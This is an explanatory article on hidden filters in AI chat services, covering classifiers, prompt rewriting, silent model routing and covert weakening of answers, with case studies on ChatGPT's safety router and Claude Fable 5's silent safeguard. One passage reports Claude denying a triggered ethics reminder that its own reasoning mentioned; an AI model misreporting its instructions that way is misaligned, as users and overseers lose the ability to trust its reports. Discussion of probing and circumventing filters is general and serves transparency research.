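# Hidden filters in AI systems: how users notice them, learn their limits and get round them

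## What is a hidden filter, and how much of it can a user see?

In an AI service, a filter is any step that blocks, changes, redirects or weakens a request or an answer. A hidden filter does this without telling the user. People mostly use AI models through a chat window, a phone app, or a programming interface (API) that lets developers build the model into their own products. Companies such as OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which runs Claude, surround the model with software that checks requests and answers, mainly to keep the model from helping with serious harm such as weapons or hacking. Some checks also serve a company's commercial interests or the wishes of a government.

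The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, describes such checks as a second line of defence after the model's training. Operators can intervene in the input, the output, the model's internal computations and its chain of thought, the working text that many models write before they answer. Users cannot see most of this.

### One request, from keyboard to screen

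Suppose a pharmacology student asks a chatbot how snake venom stops a muscle from contracting. The question is harmless, but it concerns a toxin, and some services closely monitor questions about toxicology.

A classifier, a small model that labels a request or an answer as allowed or flagged, usually checks the student's question first. Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to its Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 models, according to its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. These classifiers also check everything else the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memories, so an attached lecture handout might be flagged even if the question is not. Anthropic acknowledges that its classifiers can produce false positives, which are harmless requests flagged by mistake. Its developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*, warns that beneficial life-sciences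 work can trigger the biology category. What the student sees depends on the service. A chat app may show a message that it has blocked the request. A developer using Anthropic's API gets a response marked as a refusal, usually with a category such as "bio" or "cyber", though the category can be empty.

A service can alter a request instead of blocking it. Prompt rewriting means changing or adding to the user's words before the model receives them. In Microsoft's cloud version of DALL-E 3, an older OpenAI image generator, a language model rewrites every request to steer it away from public figures, copyrighted characters and violent or sexual material, and to add detail that improves the picture. Microsoft states in its documentation that customers cannot turn this off. Developers can read the new wording in the API's response, but users of their apps see it only if the developer chooses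 to show it. One developer, writing in the forum thread *API Image Generation in Dall-E-3 changes my original prompt without my permission*, added a sentence asking the service not to revise the prompt, but the service revised it anyway.

Chatbot companies more often add text than replace it. Each conversation in Claude's apps begins with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user does not see in the chat. Anthropic's *System Prompts* page reproduces the one for Claude Opus 4.7 from April 2026. According to that prompt, Anthropic may also send the model reminders when a message triggers a classifier. The reminders have names such as "cyber_warning" and "ethics_reminder", and Anthropic adds another, meant for long conversations, to the end of the user's own message. If the venom question triggered a reminder, the student might get a more guarded answer with no obvious sign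 of the cause.

Routing sends a request to a different model from the one the user chose. It is called a fallback when the service sends a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. For example, if a user asks Opus 5.5 a toxicology question that could serve both medicine and harm, the question goes to the older Opus 5. The user sees a notice, which is a message that a filter acted on that particular request, and Anthropic labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. ChatGPT's safety routing of September 2025 gave no such notice, and The Decoder reported that the switch became obvious only to users who asked the chatbot about it.

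A company can also leave the chosen model in place and change how it runs. One method adds a steering vector, a fixed pattern of numbers, to the model's internal activity to push its answers in some direction. Another, parameter-efficient fine-tuning, retrains a small set of the model's weights, or a small set of extra ones, to change its behaviour on certain requests. Anthropic named both methods, along with changes to the prompt, when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a safeguard against requests to help build leading AI models. The user would see an ordinary but less useful answer from the model they had picked.

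A second classifier can read the model's output, so Anthropic's API may break off an answer midway. For pictures, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes checks on the request before it reaches the image model, on all text and images that go into the model, and on the finished picture before the user sees it. OpenAI tested the system with prompts written to produce forbidden images. With GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of the two models it tested, the filters blocked 21.9% of the prompts, 1.09% yielded a forbidden image that got through, and the other 77.0% produced a harmless picture. A user who sent such a prompt would therefore usually get a different image from the one they wanted, and could not tell from the image alone whether the model or an earlier check had softened the request.

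The last place a filter can act is on the screen, where the user can see it remove text that has already appeared. Fortune (2025) described how the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, when asked about the historical significance of Tiananmen Square, began writing an account of the 1989 massacre, then replaced it with a stock apology.

### Four things a provider can disclose

Calling a filter "hidden" or "public" is too coarse, because a provider can disclose four separate things about it:

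- that the filter exists;
- what its rule is, meaning which topics or behaviour set it off and how strictly;
- that it acted on this request;
- why it acted on this request.

Providers often disclose some of these and withhold the rest. Anthropic disclosed the existence of the Fable 5 safeguard, and its rule in outline, in a 319-page system card, the technical document that accompanies a new model. Willison (2026) reproduced the passage in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, a post on his programming blog. The passage names the kinds of work affected and adds that the safeguards "will not be visible to the user", so users could not tell when the filter had acted on them. Anthropic soon replaced it with a visible fallback, as the changelog in its *System Card* (2026) records.

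When DeepSeek deletes an answer, by contrast, the user knows that something has acted on that particular answer, but the stock line gives no rule or reason.

OpenAI's checks for hacking requests are partly hidden. In *Cybersecurity checks*, a page for developers, the company explains that its systems watch for suspicious activity and that its API returns a specific error code when they restrict access. Developers can therefore learn that the filter exists and tell when it has acted. The company also writes that it acts when traffic "exceeds defined thresholds", but does not state them. The obvious reason is that published thresholds would show attackers where to stop, but secrecy also prevents honest security researchers from knowing the limits.

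Even Anthropic's current arrangement, which discloses a good deal under all four headings, leaves gaps. The company lists the topics that cause a fallback and gives a notice each time the model switches, but its help page doesn't explain the "account trust signals" it also weighs. The disclosure also may not reach the person who asked. A developer can see in the API's response that another model answered, but a student using that developer's app learns of it only if the app passes the information on.

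### Why a poor answer explains so little

Filters are only one cause of unwelcome answers. A service may also refuse a request openly. Companies also train models to decline some requests and answer others cautiously, without a separate check. OpenAI uses both training and separate checks for its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. It trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing credentials, and then added classifiers that monitor for suspicious activity.

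Standing instructions are a borderline case. In the Opus 4.7 system prompt, Anthropic told the model that shorter replies are safer if a conversation "feels risky or off". This instruction is public and works without a classifier, but it arguably meets the definition of a hidden filter because a user who gets a shorter reply is not told that the instruction caused it.

Other causes have nothing to do with the content of the request. A company may save money by serving a cheaper model, its servers may be overloaded, or an update may contain a fault. Goldman (2026) recalls in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that earlier in 2026 developers complained that unannounced changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had made it worse.

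The provider can usually tell these apart. Anthropic's API reports overloads and server errors separately from refusals by a classifier. A user in a chat window sees only the text. In February 2026 a programmer noticed that OpenAI's Codex had become slower and felt different. The programmer wrote in *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the forum Hacker News, that Codex's logs listed the older GPT-5.2 as the model answering. Few users would think to check the logs, and a model's name there does not show whether a safety check, a shortage of computing power or a bug caused the switch. On OpenAI's own forum, in the thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, one user attributed slow replies to launch-day load, while another blamed faulty security checks and secret tests of different models. ChatGPT's routing had met similar suspicion in 2025. OpenAI described it as a way to bring more suitable models to conversations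 that show signs of acute distress, but paying subscribers quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* saw it as a switch to inferior ones.

A poor answer is weak evidence of a hidden filter, as some rough arithmetic shows. Anthropic estimated that the first Fable 5 safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, or three requests in ten thousand. Assume, for illustration, that one answer in twenty is poor for ordinary reasons and that every answer the safeguard touches is poor. Ten thousand requests would then produce about 500 poor answers with ordinary causes and 3 caused by the safeguard. A user who blamed the filter for a poor answer would be right about once in 170 times. Anthropic expected the affected requests to be concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, and users in those organisations would be right far more often. But an organisation could only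 guess from the published outline whether it was among them.

A user can ask the chatbot directly, which may work for finding out which model is active. OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that ChatGPT would name the model when asked. Asking seems much less dependable for finding out about added instructions. The blog post *The First Rule of Ethics Reminders* describes an exchange in which Claude's visible reasoning mentioned that an ethics reminder had been triggered, but Claude then told the developer that no such reminder existed. This is one informal experiment, but a model's account of its own instructions is generated text like the rest of its output, and a user has no independent way to check it. Reading the published system prompt does not settle the matter either. When Willison traced a rule that was missing from it, Claude attributed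 the rule to further instructions that the service adds depending on which features are in use.

### What users may do about it

Users may most often do nothing about a filter, because they haven't noticed it. A student might read a thin answer about snake venom, assume it is the best the model can do, and perhaps use it in an essay. Such users don't complain, so complaints are a poor guide to how often filters operate.

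A user who suspects a filter can probe it by sending varied requests to learn its limits. Users compare results and form folk theories, which are informal accounts of how an opaque system works. Some go further and carry out an audit, a systematic outside test of what a system blocks or serves. The Decoder reported on one user's technical review of ChatGPT's routing, which found that even harmless emotional or personal messages often went to the stricter model.

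Users who probe a filter can be charged or lose access. Anthropic charges API customers for some refusals even when the model has written nothing. It does this in categories where it measures few false positives, and says the charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get round its safeguards. OpenAI may temporarily withdraw access to its most cyber-capable models from a user, or from a whole organisation if it has not given its users separate identifiers. From the information a machine has, a student who rephrases the venom question five times resembles someone looking for a way past the filter.

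Some users respond to a filter by circumvention, which means getting the blocked content or service in spite of it. Others choose exit, which means leaving for another service, and others stop raising the subject. Researchers speak of a chilling effect when people give up lawful speech or enquiry because they fear that someone is watching and may flag or punish them. This effect is hard to measure because the evidence is the questions people didn't ask. Whichever way they respond, users can also lose trust in the service, and not only on the filtered topic. Someone who learns that a service has secretly weakened one answer has some reason to doubt its other answers, including unfiltered ones.

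### What censorship and moderation can teach, and where they mislead

Researchers have studied all these responses for longer outside AI, among people who live with internet censorship, social media moderation or government surveillance. The most important similarity is that an operator removes or weakens something under rules it does not fully publish, and the person affected sees a gap with several possible explanations. For example, a censored website can look like a failed connection, and a post whose reach a platform has quietly reduced can look like one that nobody liked.

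State censorship operates inside some chatbots, even for accounts that appear to be outside China. *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports a test of three Chinese chatbots, with questions in simplified Chinese from accounts set to New York. When a question touched on the legitimacy of the one-party state, the chatbots returned the government's authorised wording verbatim.

The comparison is weaker because chats are private. Someone who posts on a social network can ask a friend whether the post is still visible, but a chat has no audience to ask. A friend who types the same question has a different history and stored memories, and perhaps a different standing with the provider. People may also be franker in a chat than in a public post, so they have more to lose if they believe someone is reading.

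A chatbot's answers also vary between attempts. A blocked web address usually stays blocked for a while, so a user can confirm the block by trying again. NBC News' *On DeepSeek, you can watch AI navigate censorship in real time* found that DeepSeek sometimes deleted its answer to a question and sometimes answered the same question at once. The language of the question also matters. In a test published by The Asia Business Daily, Korean journalists saw deletions when they asked in English but no significant censorship when they asked in Korean. Models vary their wording even when no filter acts, and Microsoft notes that its prompt rewriting does too. A single blocked attempt is therefore weaker evidence with a chatbot than with a website, and the filter may still be there after a successful one.

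The largest difference is probably how easily people can leave. Someone behind a national firewall needs special software to reach the outside web, and someone who quits a social network loses their contacts there, but a chatbot user can open a rival service in another tab. DeepSeek users can even download the model and run it elsewhere, and the censorship seems to be mainly in the company's own chat service. Chatbot users should therefore be more likely to leave, and less likely to devise elaborate workarounds, than the people in studies of national censorship, at least where only one company filters the topic. Leaving helps less when rivals filter the same things. OpenAI and Anthropic both run classifiers for hacking, so a security researcher who switches from one to the other may meet much the same obstacle.

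## What happened when AI companies filtered without telling users?

OpenAI and Anthropic have each had to publicly explain a hidden filter. OpenAI's filter moved emotional messages in ChatGPT to a different model. Anthropic's made Claude Fable 5 less useful to people building rival AI models. Each company had published something about its filter beforehand, so the disputes were largely about the lack of notice to users and how broadly the filters applied.

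### ChatGPT's safety router

OpenAI announced the router before anyone reported seeing it in use. In a blog post of September 2, 2025, *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, the company promised to begin sending sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of "acute distress", to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. It said the switch would happen whichever model the user had first selected. Reece (2025), a software developer who quoted the plan on his blog, welcomed it and regretted only that it had not come sooner.

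Some ChatGPT users already distrusted automatic switching between models. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it added a router that chose a model for each prompt. The Decoder reported that they found the router opaque and suspected OpenAI of sending costly requests to cheaper models. OpenAI responded by letting users choose automatic, fast or thinking mode. Users could also hover over the "Regenerate" button to see which model had answered.

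On September 27 an investigation of the new safety router appeared on X. According to *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, a user's write-up, the evidence came from telemetry, the technical data that software records about its own operation. The data showed an "auto-switcher" passing messages to gpt-5-chat-safety, a model OpenAI had not documented. The discovery depended on a model's name in data that few people look at, much like the later discovery of GPT-5.2 in Codex's logs.

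OpenAI's Nick Turley confirmed the router within a day. In the statement that Willison reproduced, he acknowledged the "strong reactions to 4o responses", meaning answers in chats with GPT-4o, an older model with devoted users. He said OpenAI was testing a system that might switch to a reasoning model, or to a GPT-5 model designed for extra care, when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". The system judged each message separately, and the switch was temporary. A novelist working with GPT-4o might therefore type one line about a character's grief, get a single reply in a different tone from another model, and then find GPT-4o back for the next paragraph, with no explanation on the screen.

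The Decoder noticed that Turley's description was broader than the "acute distress" in OpenAI's original announcement. OpenAI had mentioned acute distress only as one example of a sensitive conversation, so the wider scope did not strictly contradict the announcement. But people who read the September 2 post could reasonably have expected a measure for emergencies. The post also described a switch to a reasoning model, which sounds like an upgrade, but users found a special safety variant.

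Paying subscribers objected most to losing control over which model they used, a choice they thought they had paid for. TechRadar reported that they could not turn the routing off and that it was not particularly clear when they had been switched to another model. One user complained of "secret safety routers and a model picker that's now basically UI theater", meaning that the menu for choosing a model was only for show. It made matters worse that on September 16 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had set out a principle that the company should "treat our adult users like adults". Some of the angriest users belonged to Keep4o, a campaign to keep GPT-4o that researchers have since studied.

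There is a fair case for not letting users turn the router off, since the people it was meant to protect might be the first to do so. That does not explain why OpenAI didn't notify users, although a message implying that ChatGPT had detected distress could upset someone already struggling or annoy someone writing fiction. As a compromise, OpenAI could have labelled each answer with the model's name without giving the reason.

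The router was also likely to catch many people who were not in distress. In a later account of its work on sensitive conversations, OpenAI said that those raising concerns about psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking were extremely rare. Even accurate filters produce many false positives when the events they look for are rare. Suppose 100 in 100,000 conversations involve a real crisis, and a classifier catches 95 of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag about 1,100 conversations, of which only 95 would be real crises. These numbers are invented, but they are consistent with the user's review mentioned earlier, in which harmless emotional messages triggered the router.

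In his statement, Turley defended the router and neither apologized nor offered to let users opt out. OpenAI later worked partly on the models themselves. It wrote detailed guides to the features of sensitive conversations, and uses them to train its models and track how well they respond before and after release. If the model a user has chosen handles distress well, there is less need to switch to another. Distrust of routing in general has lasted longer. When OpenAI rearranged ChatGPT's menus in 2026, The Decoder still called the routing system a sore spot and recalled the old suspicion that it was meant to save computing costs.

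### The invisible safeguard in Claude Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the first model in its Mythos class that the general public could use. Anthropic had restricted an earlier one, Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. In the launch announcement, Anthropic described new classifiers for three subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). If a classifier flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 would answer it, and Anthropic promised to tell the user each time.

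A fourth safeguard appeared only in the system card. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay published the day after the release, compared the two documents and called the omission misleading. The passage in the card concerned "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced large language models. Anthropic's examples were pretraining pipelines (the systems for a model's first and largest stage of training), infrastructure for training across many machines, and machine-learning chip design.

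Anthropic cited safety, saying it was concerned about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. Its terms of service already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but the terms couldn't stop customers from breaking them, and Anthropic wanted to avoid helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms". The same rule also protects Anthropic from competitors, which was the starting point for much of the later criticism.

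Anthropic listed three ways of weakening Fable 5's answers to these requests. The simplest is to modify the prompt. For instance, Anthropic could add an instruction to keep to general principles, and the user would get a vaguer reply than the question required.

The second method uses a steering vector. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. Researchers can record these numbers for two sets of examples that differ in one respect, such as vague and detailed answers, and subtract the second set's average from the first's. The result, *v*, is a direction that roughly corresponds to the difference. Software can then add α*v* to a layer's numbers, where α sets the strength of the change. A small α might make the answers slightly vaguer, while a large one can make them incoherent.

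The third method is parameter-efficient fine-tuning, or PEFT. In a common version, engineers leave a large table of the model's weights, *W*, unchanged and train two much thinner tables, *B* and *A*. The model then runs with *W* + *BA*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while *B* and *A*, at width 8, hold 65,536 between them, or about 0.4% as many. Such an add-on takes little storage, and a company can switch it on only for flagged requests.

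Anthropic did not specify which of these it used, or how much worse the answers would be. The revised card describes the original safeguard only as a change to Claude's capabilities while the model is running, and adds that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures. Anthropic reports these failures because it checks its models for signs of distress, and it found no increase in such signs with the version it launched. The failures also suggest that it is difficult to weaken a model without causing obvious faults, which users could have noticed.

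Anthropic's estimate of 0.03% of traffic is small partly because it averages over everyone. If the affected organisations, fewer than 0.1% of all organisations, sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would affect roughly three in ten of their requests. AI developers probably send much more than the average customer, which would lower that share, but the safeguard could still affect them regularly.

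### Found in a document, withdrawn in a day

The safeguard became widely known because people read the system card. Jonathon Ready, who runs a small travel app, wrote a post about it that reached a wider audience through Willison's blog. He published the post on the day of the release and reported no bad answers from Fable 5, but he was surprised to find such a passage in a model card. It worried him because he had trained some of the AI components in his own app, including one that reorders search results. He argued that techniques once confined to AI laboratories are now common in ordinary software companies, and that Anthropic had given examples of frontier development without clearly defining its limits. If Claude gave him poor advice, he would have no way of knowing whether a hidden policy was the cause.

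Users might have needed a long time to discover the safeguard from the answers alone. After Anthropic made the safeguard visible, one person who commented on the *Silent safeguards* essay was checking possibly faulty mathematics in a machine-learning paper when a notice appeared saying that Opus 4.8 had taken over. The commenter wrote that the quality of the work was high and that only the notice had revealed the change. This is a single anecdote, but one might expect a switch to a different model to be easier to spot than a slightly weakened answer.

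Several news reports got the details wrong. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reported that researchers noticed Fable 5 quietly rerouting their requests, but Anthropic stated in the original passage that Fable 5 would not fall back to another model for these requests. WinBuzzer (2026) described the safeguard as a measure against distillation, but the same passage listed distillation among the subjects with a visible fallback.

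Criticism began within hours of the release, and Goldman collected much of it. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access to the best models for his research "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, wrote that Anthropic's "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that companies use AI safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its top model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led an Anthropic project to develop an AI scientist, mocked a model that would become "a bit dumb" at the AI part of Alzheimer's research.

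The *Silent safeguards* essay separates these critics' two complaints, that Anthropic was withholding capabilities from AI research and that it was doing so silently. Howard's objection would stand even if Anthropic notified every affected user, while Ready objected mainly to not knowing. The essay also describes an effect on people whose requests the safeguard may never have acted on. The writer asked friends in technical AI safety research whether their work would trigger it. Almost none could tell, and they hesitated to use Fable 5 at all. This was an informal sample from the first 24 hours, but it shows how a filter aimed at 0.03% of traffic could influence many more users than it directly affected.

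On Wednesday, June 10, the day after the release, Anthropic announced that it would tell users about the filtering (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). It published a revised system card on June 11. A spokesperson apologised and said, "We made the wrong tradeoff."

Anthropic explained the original choice in a post from its developer account, which Willison reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026). It had wanted to release the model quickly and safely. Anthropic argued that a visible safeguard takes longer to build because people can probe it, so it has to be robust, while an invisible one "can be targeted more narrowly", with very few false positives. By this reasoning, secrecy also benefited ordinary users, because fewer harmless requests would trigger the filter. But the claim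 about false positives had a weakness, since affected users didn't know the filter had been triggered and so couldn't report mistakes. Only Anthropic could count the errors, and it had fewer complaints to help it find them.

Under the new arrangement, Anthropic kept the restriction but told users when it applied. Its apps visibly switched flagged requests to Opus 4.8, while the API refused them and gave a reason unless the developer had chosen an automatic fallback. Willison welcomed the notice but thought it would be much better to drop this category of refusals entirely. A spokesperson also told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the safeguards would keep foreign adversaries from using Claude to improve their AI chips and erode an American advantage. The original passage had not given this reason, and the addition made the filter's purpose, if anything, less clear.

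According to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, an archive page for the system card, Anthropic suspended all access to both models on June 12, very soon after the new arrangement began, following a US government directive on export controls. It later restored access.

### The cost of visible filters

When Anthropic apologized, it also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. The fullest figures come from the cybersecurity and biology filters, which were visible from the start. Anthropic said at launch that fallbacks occurred in less than 5% of sessions overall. It had deliberately made the biology filter very broad, so most questions about biology or chemistry went to Opus 4.8.

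Independent testers met the filters far more often. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on roughly 8% of the tasks in its main index. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long practical tasks, Fable 5 refused about 35%. Vals AI, another testing firm, ran the model on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. It scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions and 55.56% when each refusal counted as a failure. The gap implies that the classifiers stopped more than a third of the questions. Such tests contain much more advanced science than everyday chats do, so they overstate how often a typical user would meet the filters, though they may be closer to a working biologist's experience.

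Software developers encountered the filters too. Anthropic reported safety refusals in 20.9% of Fable 5's trials on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of practical coding tasks. Opus 4.8 completed those trials. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, compared with 88% for Mythos 5, the same underlying model without some of the safeguards.

Even a visible fallback was easy to overlook in some products. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log event and did not mark the answer, so testers had to search the logs to learn which model had done which task.

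On August 7, 2026, Anthropic narrowed the biology filter. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company admits that it launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. It expected this to frustrate legitimate users, but judged that waiting for a better classifier would delay the release by weeks or months. To improve the classifier, Anthropic rewrote its "constitution", the rules that separate restricted from allowed content, to describe harmless uses in more detail. It also consulted experts inside and outside the company, produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%.

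That figure covers all biology fallbacks, so it doesn't directly measure how many of the remaining ones are mistakes. Anthropic concedes that some will be, because the classifier still flags some very probably harmless requests as a safety margin. Questions about lab results, symptoms and schoolwork should now mostly get through. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a less capable model, which by August was Opus 5. To illustrate the difficulty, Anthropic points out that scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, from snake venom components that make blood pressure crash. The classifier could still flag the pharmacology student's question about venom.

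The *Silent safeguards* essay had predicted that hidden filters would improve more slowly than visible ones, because users cannot report errors they never see. The biology filter gives this some support. Its users could see which requests it had flagged, they complained, and Anthropic corrected it within two months. But the company had already promised at launch to narrow the filter as soon as possible, so the complaints may have mattered less than it seems.

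The corrections came too late to satisfy some users. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (September 2026) gave the same 85% figure for medical and biology questions, and reported that some users could see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. He stands to gain when customers use several models, so his remark is only modest evidence that people were leaving.

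Anthropic has kept its filters visible but varied how much they cover. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, the company's next Opus model, Claude Opus 5, had fewer cybersecurity fallbacks than Fable 5 and none for biology, because Anthropic considered it less dangerous in that field. *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for the current Fable model, still says that many flagged queries go to less capable models. It also invites security and life-science teams to apply for adjusted safeguards if the filters disrupt legitimate work.

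### An older case, and a comparison

Google went through a similar dispute in February 2024, when Gemini's image generator drew Nazi-era German soldiers and other historical figures as people of various ethnicities. Some users questioned the chatbot, and its replies suggested that the service added words about ethnicity or gender to their prompts. Those replies proved little by themselves, but Google confirmed that it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people and had failed to allow for requests where a range was plainly wrong. Google stopped generating pictures of people about three weeks after launching the feature, and began to restore them for some paying users that August.

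Gemini's was the only one of the three filters revealed by its output, because the pictures were absurd. The comparison below can include only filters that somebody found. It would miss a filter that left no odd pictures, no model name in the data and no paragraph in a system card, so the short delays are weak evidence of how long a typical hidden filter stays hidden.

| Case | What the company hid | How it came out | How long that took | What changed |
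|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini images, 2024 | How it adjusted requests for pictures of people | Users saw historically false pictures | About three weeks from launch | Google stopped generating people for about six months |
| ChatGPT safety router, 2025 | Which messages it switched, and to which model | An investigation found an undocumented model in telemetry | 25 days after the announcement; Turley gave no start date for the test | OpenAI confirmed the router within a day and defended it |
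| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | Whether the safeguard had weakened a particular answer | Readers found a passage in the system card | Hours | Anthropic apologised the next day and switched to a visible fallback |

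## Can users tell that they are being filtered?

Readers learned of the Fable 5 safeguard from a document, and the evidence for ChatGPT's router was a model's name in technical data. Nobody had to recognise a filtered answer in either case. Research on older kinds of filtering suggests that this is typical. Many people are subject to a filter for years without knowing that it exists, and people who do know about it often don't notice when it is acting. Others feel sure that they have been filtered but cannot check.

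### Living with a filter for years

Facebook's News Feed filters far more than any AI safeguard does. Every time someone opens the site, it selects some of their friends' posts and leaves out the rest. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois, all but one of whom used the site at least once a day. The researchers asked each of them whether a hypothetical friend's public story would appear in their feed. Twenty-five of the 40, or 62.5%, did not know that Facebook left anything out. Even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. But the researchers chose participants to roughly match the US population in age, gender, race and social class, so they were probably not unusually naive.

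The unaware participants had other explanations for the posts they missed. Some thought they had scrolled too quickly or visited too rarely. Others had drawn conclusions about their friends. Seven had assumed that certain friends didn't post, and one had taken a friend's silence to mean that the two of them weren't close. The researchers learned this when they showed participants everything their friends had posted beside what Facebook had displayed.

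Users' awareness of the filter had no noticeable connection with how long they had been members, how many friends they had or what share of posts Facebook hid from them. The 15 people who knew about the filter were more active users. All of them posted, and all had adjusted their feed settings at some point, though some may have done so because they already knew. Twelve of them had worked it out by comparison, for instance by noticing that a few friends filled most of the feed.

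State censorship is more notorious, but many people living under it don't know about it either. Margaret Roberts's *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2017) reports a representative survey of urban residents in which only half of the internet users knew that the Great Firewall, China's system for blocking foreign websites, existed. According to a summary of her book *Censored*, 60% of respondents to the 2015 survey had ever used the internet, and 52% of those knew about the Firewall and that there were ways round it. That is less than a third of everyone surveyed.

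In *Internet Censorship in China* (2015), Wang and Mark found more awareness of censorship than Roberts did. Of the 502 internet users in mainland China who answered their online survey in early 2014, 69.5% said they knew that censorship existed and 4.8% said it did not. Another 24.1% chose an option that combined "don't know" with "not willing to answer", so some of them may have known about censorship but preferred not to say. The sample probably explains much of the difference from Roberts's figure. Wang and Mark recruited through friends, colleagues and online forums, and about 90% of their respondents had a degree, compared with about 20% of Chinese internet users. They also defined censorship and gave examples at the start of the survey.

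People can know that censorship exists without noticing when it happens. Among respondents who knew about censorship, 15.2% had learned of it mainly from the media or other people, and 37.2% said they encountered it no more than once a month. Wang and Mark took this second figure as a sign that censorship is uncommon in daily use, but respondents could count only the cases they noticed, and a missing search result is easy to overlook.

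### Slow connections and error pages

Roberts argues that most Chinese censorship works through what she calls friction, which makes information slower or harder to reach without forbidding it. Her doctoral dissertation, *Fear, Friction, and Flooding* (2014), gives the example of Google, which stopped censoring its Chinese search results in 2010. The government then let through only about a quarter of requests to Gmail and to Google's social network, which looks to a user like a bad connection. If each attempt had an independent one-in-four chance of success, someone who tried four times would get through at least once about 68% of the time.

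Roberts was in China that summer and interviewed young internet users. Most of those who had used Gmail had switched to Chinese services, and many did not know that the government had caused the delays. A minority did know, and put up with the slow service in protest. The interviews were informal, and Google was also losing ground to a Chinese rival for other reasons. Still, the interviews show that a filter can change what people do without their knowing about it.

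An error page is much harder to overlook. The summary of *Censored* describes an experiment in which some people trying to read an online article saw a notice that it was blocked. They were more likely to keep reading about the topic and less likely to support internet regulation afterwards, so they had evidently understood what happened. People may not recognise a less explicit block. Roberts told the commission that many would blame an internet error or a computer problem, and that most users will not notice when other people's posts go missing.

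Chatbot filtering can be obvious or hard to notice. When DeepSeek deletes an answer that has already begun to appear, the user sees something close to an error page. When a chatbot gives a less detailed answer, or switches to a weaker model without notice, the effect is more like a slow connection, because the user still gets an answer and can easily blame the model's ordinary limits.

### What people notice in a chatbot's answer

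Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, tested whether people notice manipulation in chatbot replies. They showed 34 participants eleven pairs of replies to the same requests. One reply in each pair contained a "dark pattern", a manipulative or deceptive feature, and the other was neutral. The researchers did not tell participants this. They asked whether anything in each pair felt manipulative or deceptive.

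One pair of replies tested whether participants could recognise undisclosed advertising. A user who has just installed smart lights asks which colour would help them fall asleep. The neutral reply explains how to set the lights, while the other recommends warm colours and then lists night lights to buy, with brand names and prices. Thirty-one of the 34 participants recognised the sales pitch. Far fewer noticed subtler patterns, with 19 noticing that a reply was padded and 17 noticing excessive flattery.

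Shi and colleagues give two overall recognition figures that do not agree. They report 310 recognitions out of a possible 374 (82.9%), but also an average of about 7.5 patterns out of 11 per person, which would make about 255 recognitions (68%). The counts for individual patterns fit the lower figure better.

Even 68% is probably more than people would notice in ordinary use. Participants had a neutral reply to compare with the manipulative one and a researcher asking them about manipulation, and chatbot users normally have neither. The advertisement was also blunt. Participants were all under 30 and many studied computing or design, which may also have helped, although those who rated their own understanding of AI highly were not consistently better at spotting the patterns.

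Experiments on website design have found a similar difference between blunt and subtle methods. Shi and colleagues summarise one by Luguri and Strahilevitz, in which subtle tricks more than doubled the sign-up rate for a suspicious service and people often didn't notice them, while aggressive tricks provoked a backlash.

None of these experiments tested a safety filter, which is probably harder to notice because it often removes content. Participants in the chatbot study reacted to visible things in the text, such as a product list, a fake licence number or an intrusive question. When a reply was merely agreeable or wordy, they often assumed that chatbots normally write that way. Users could make the same assumption about a vague answer on snake venom. A more direct test would give each person a single reply, secretly omit a paragraph or swap the model for some of them, and ask only afterwards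 whether anything seemed wrong.

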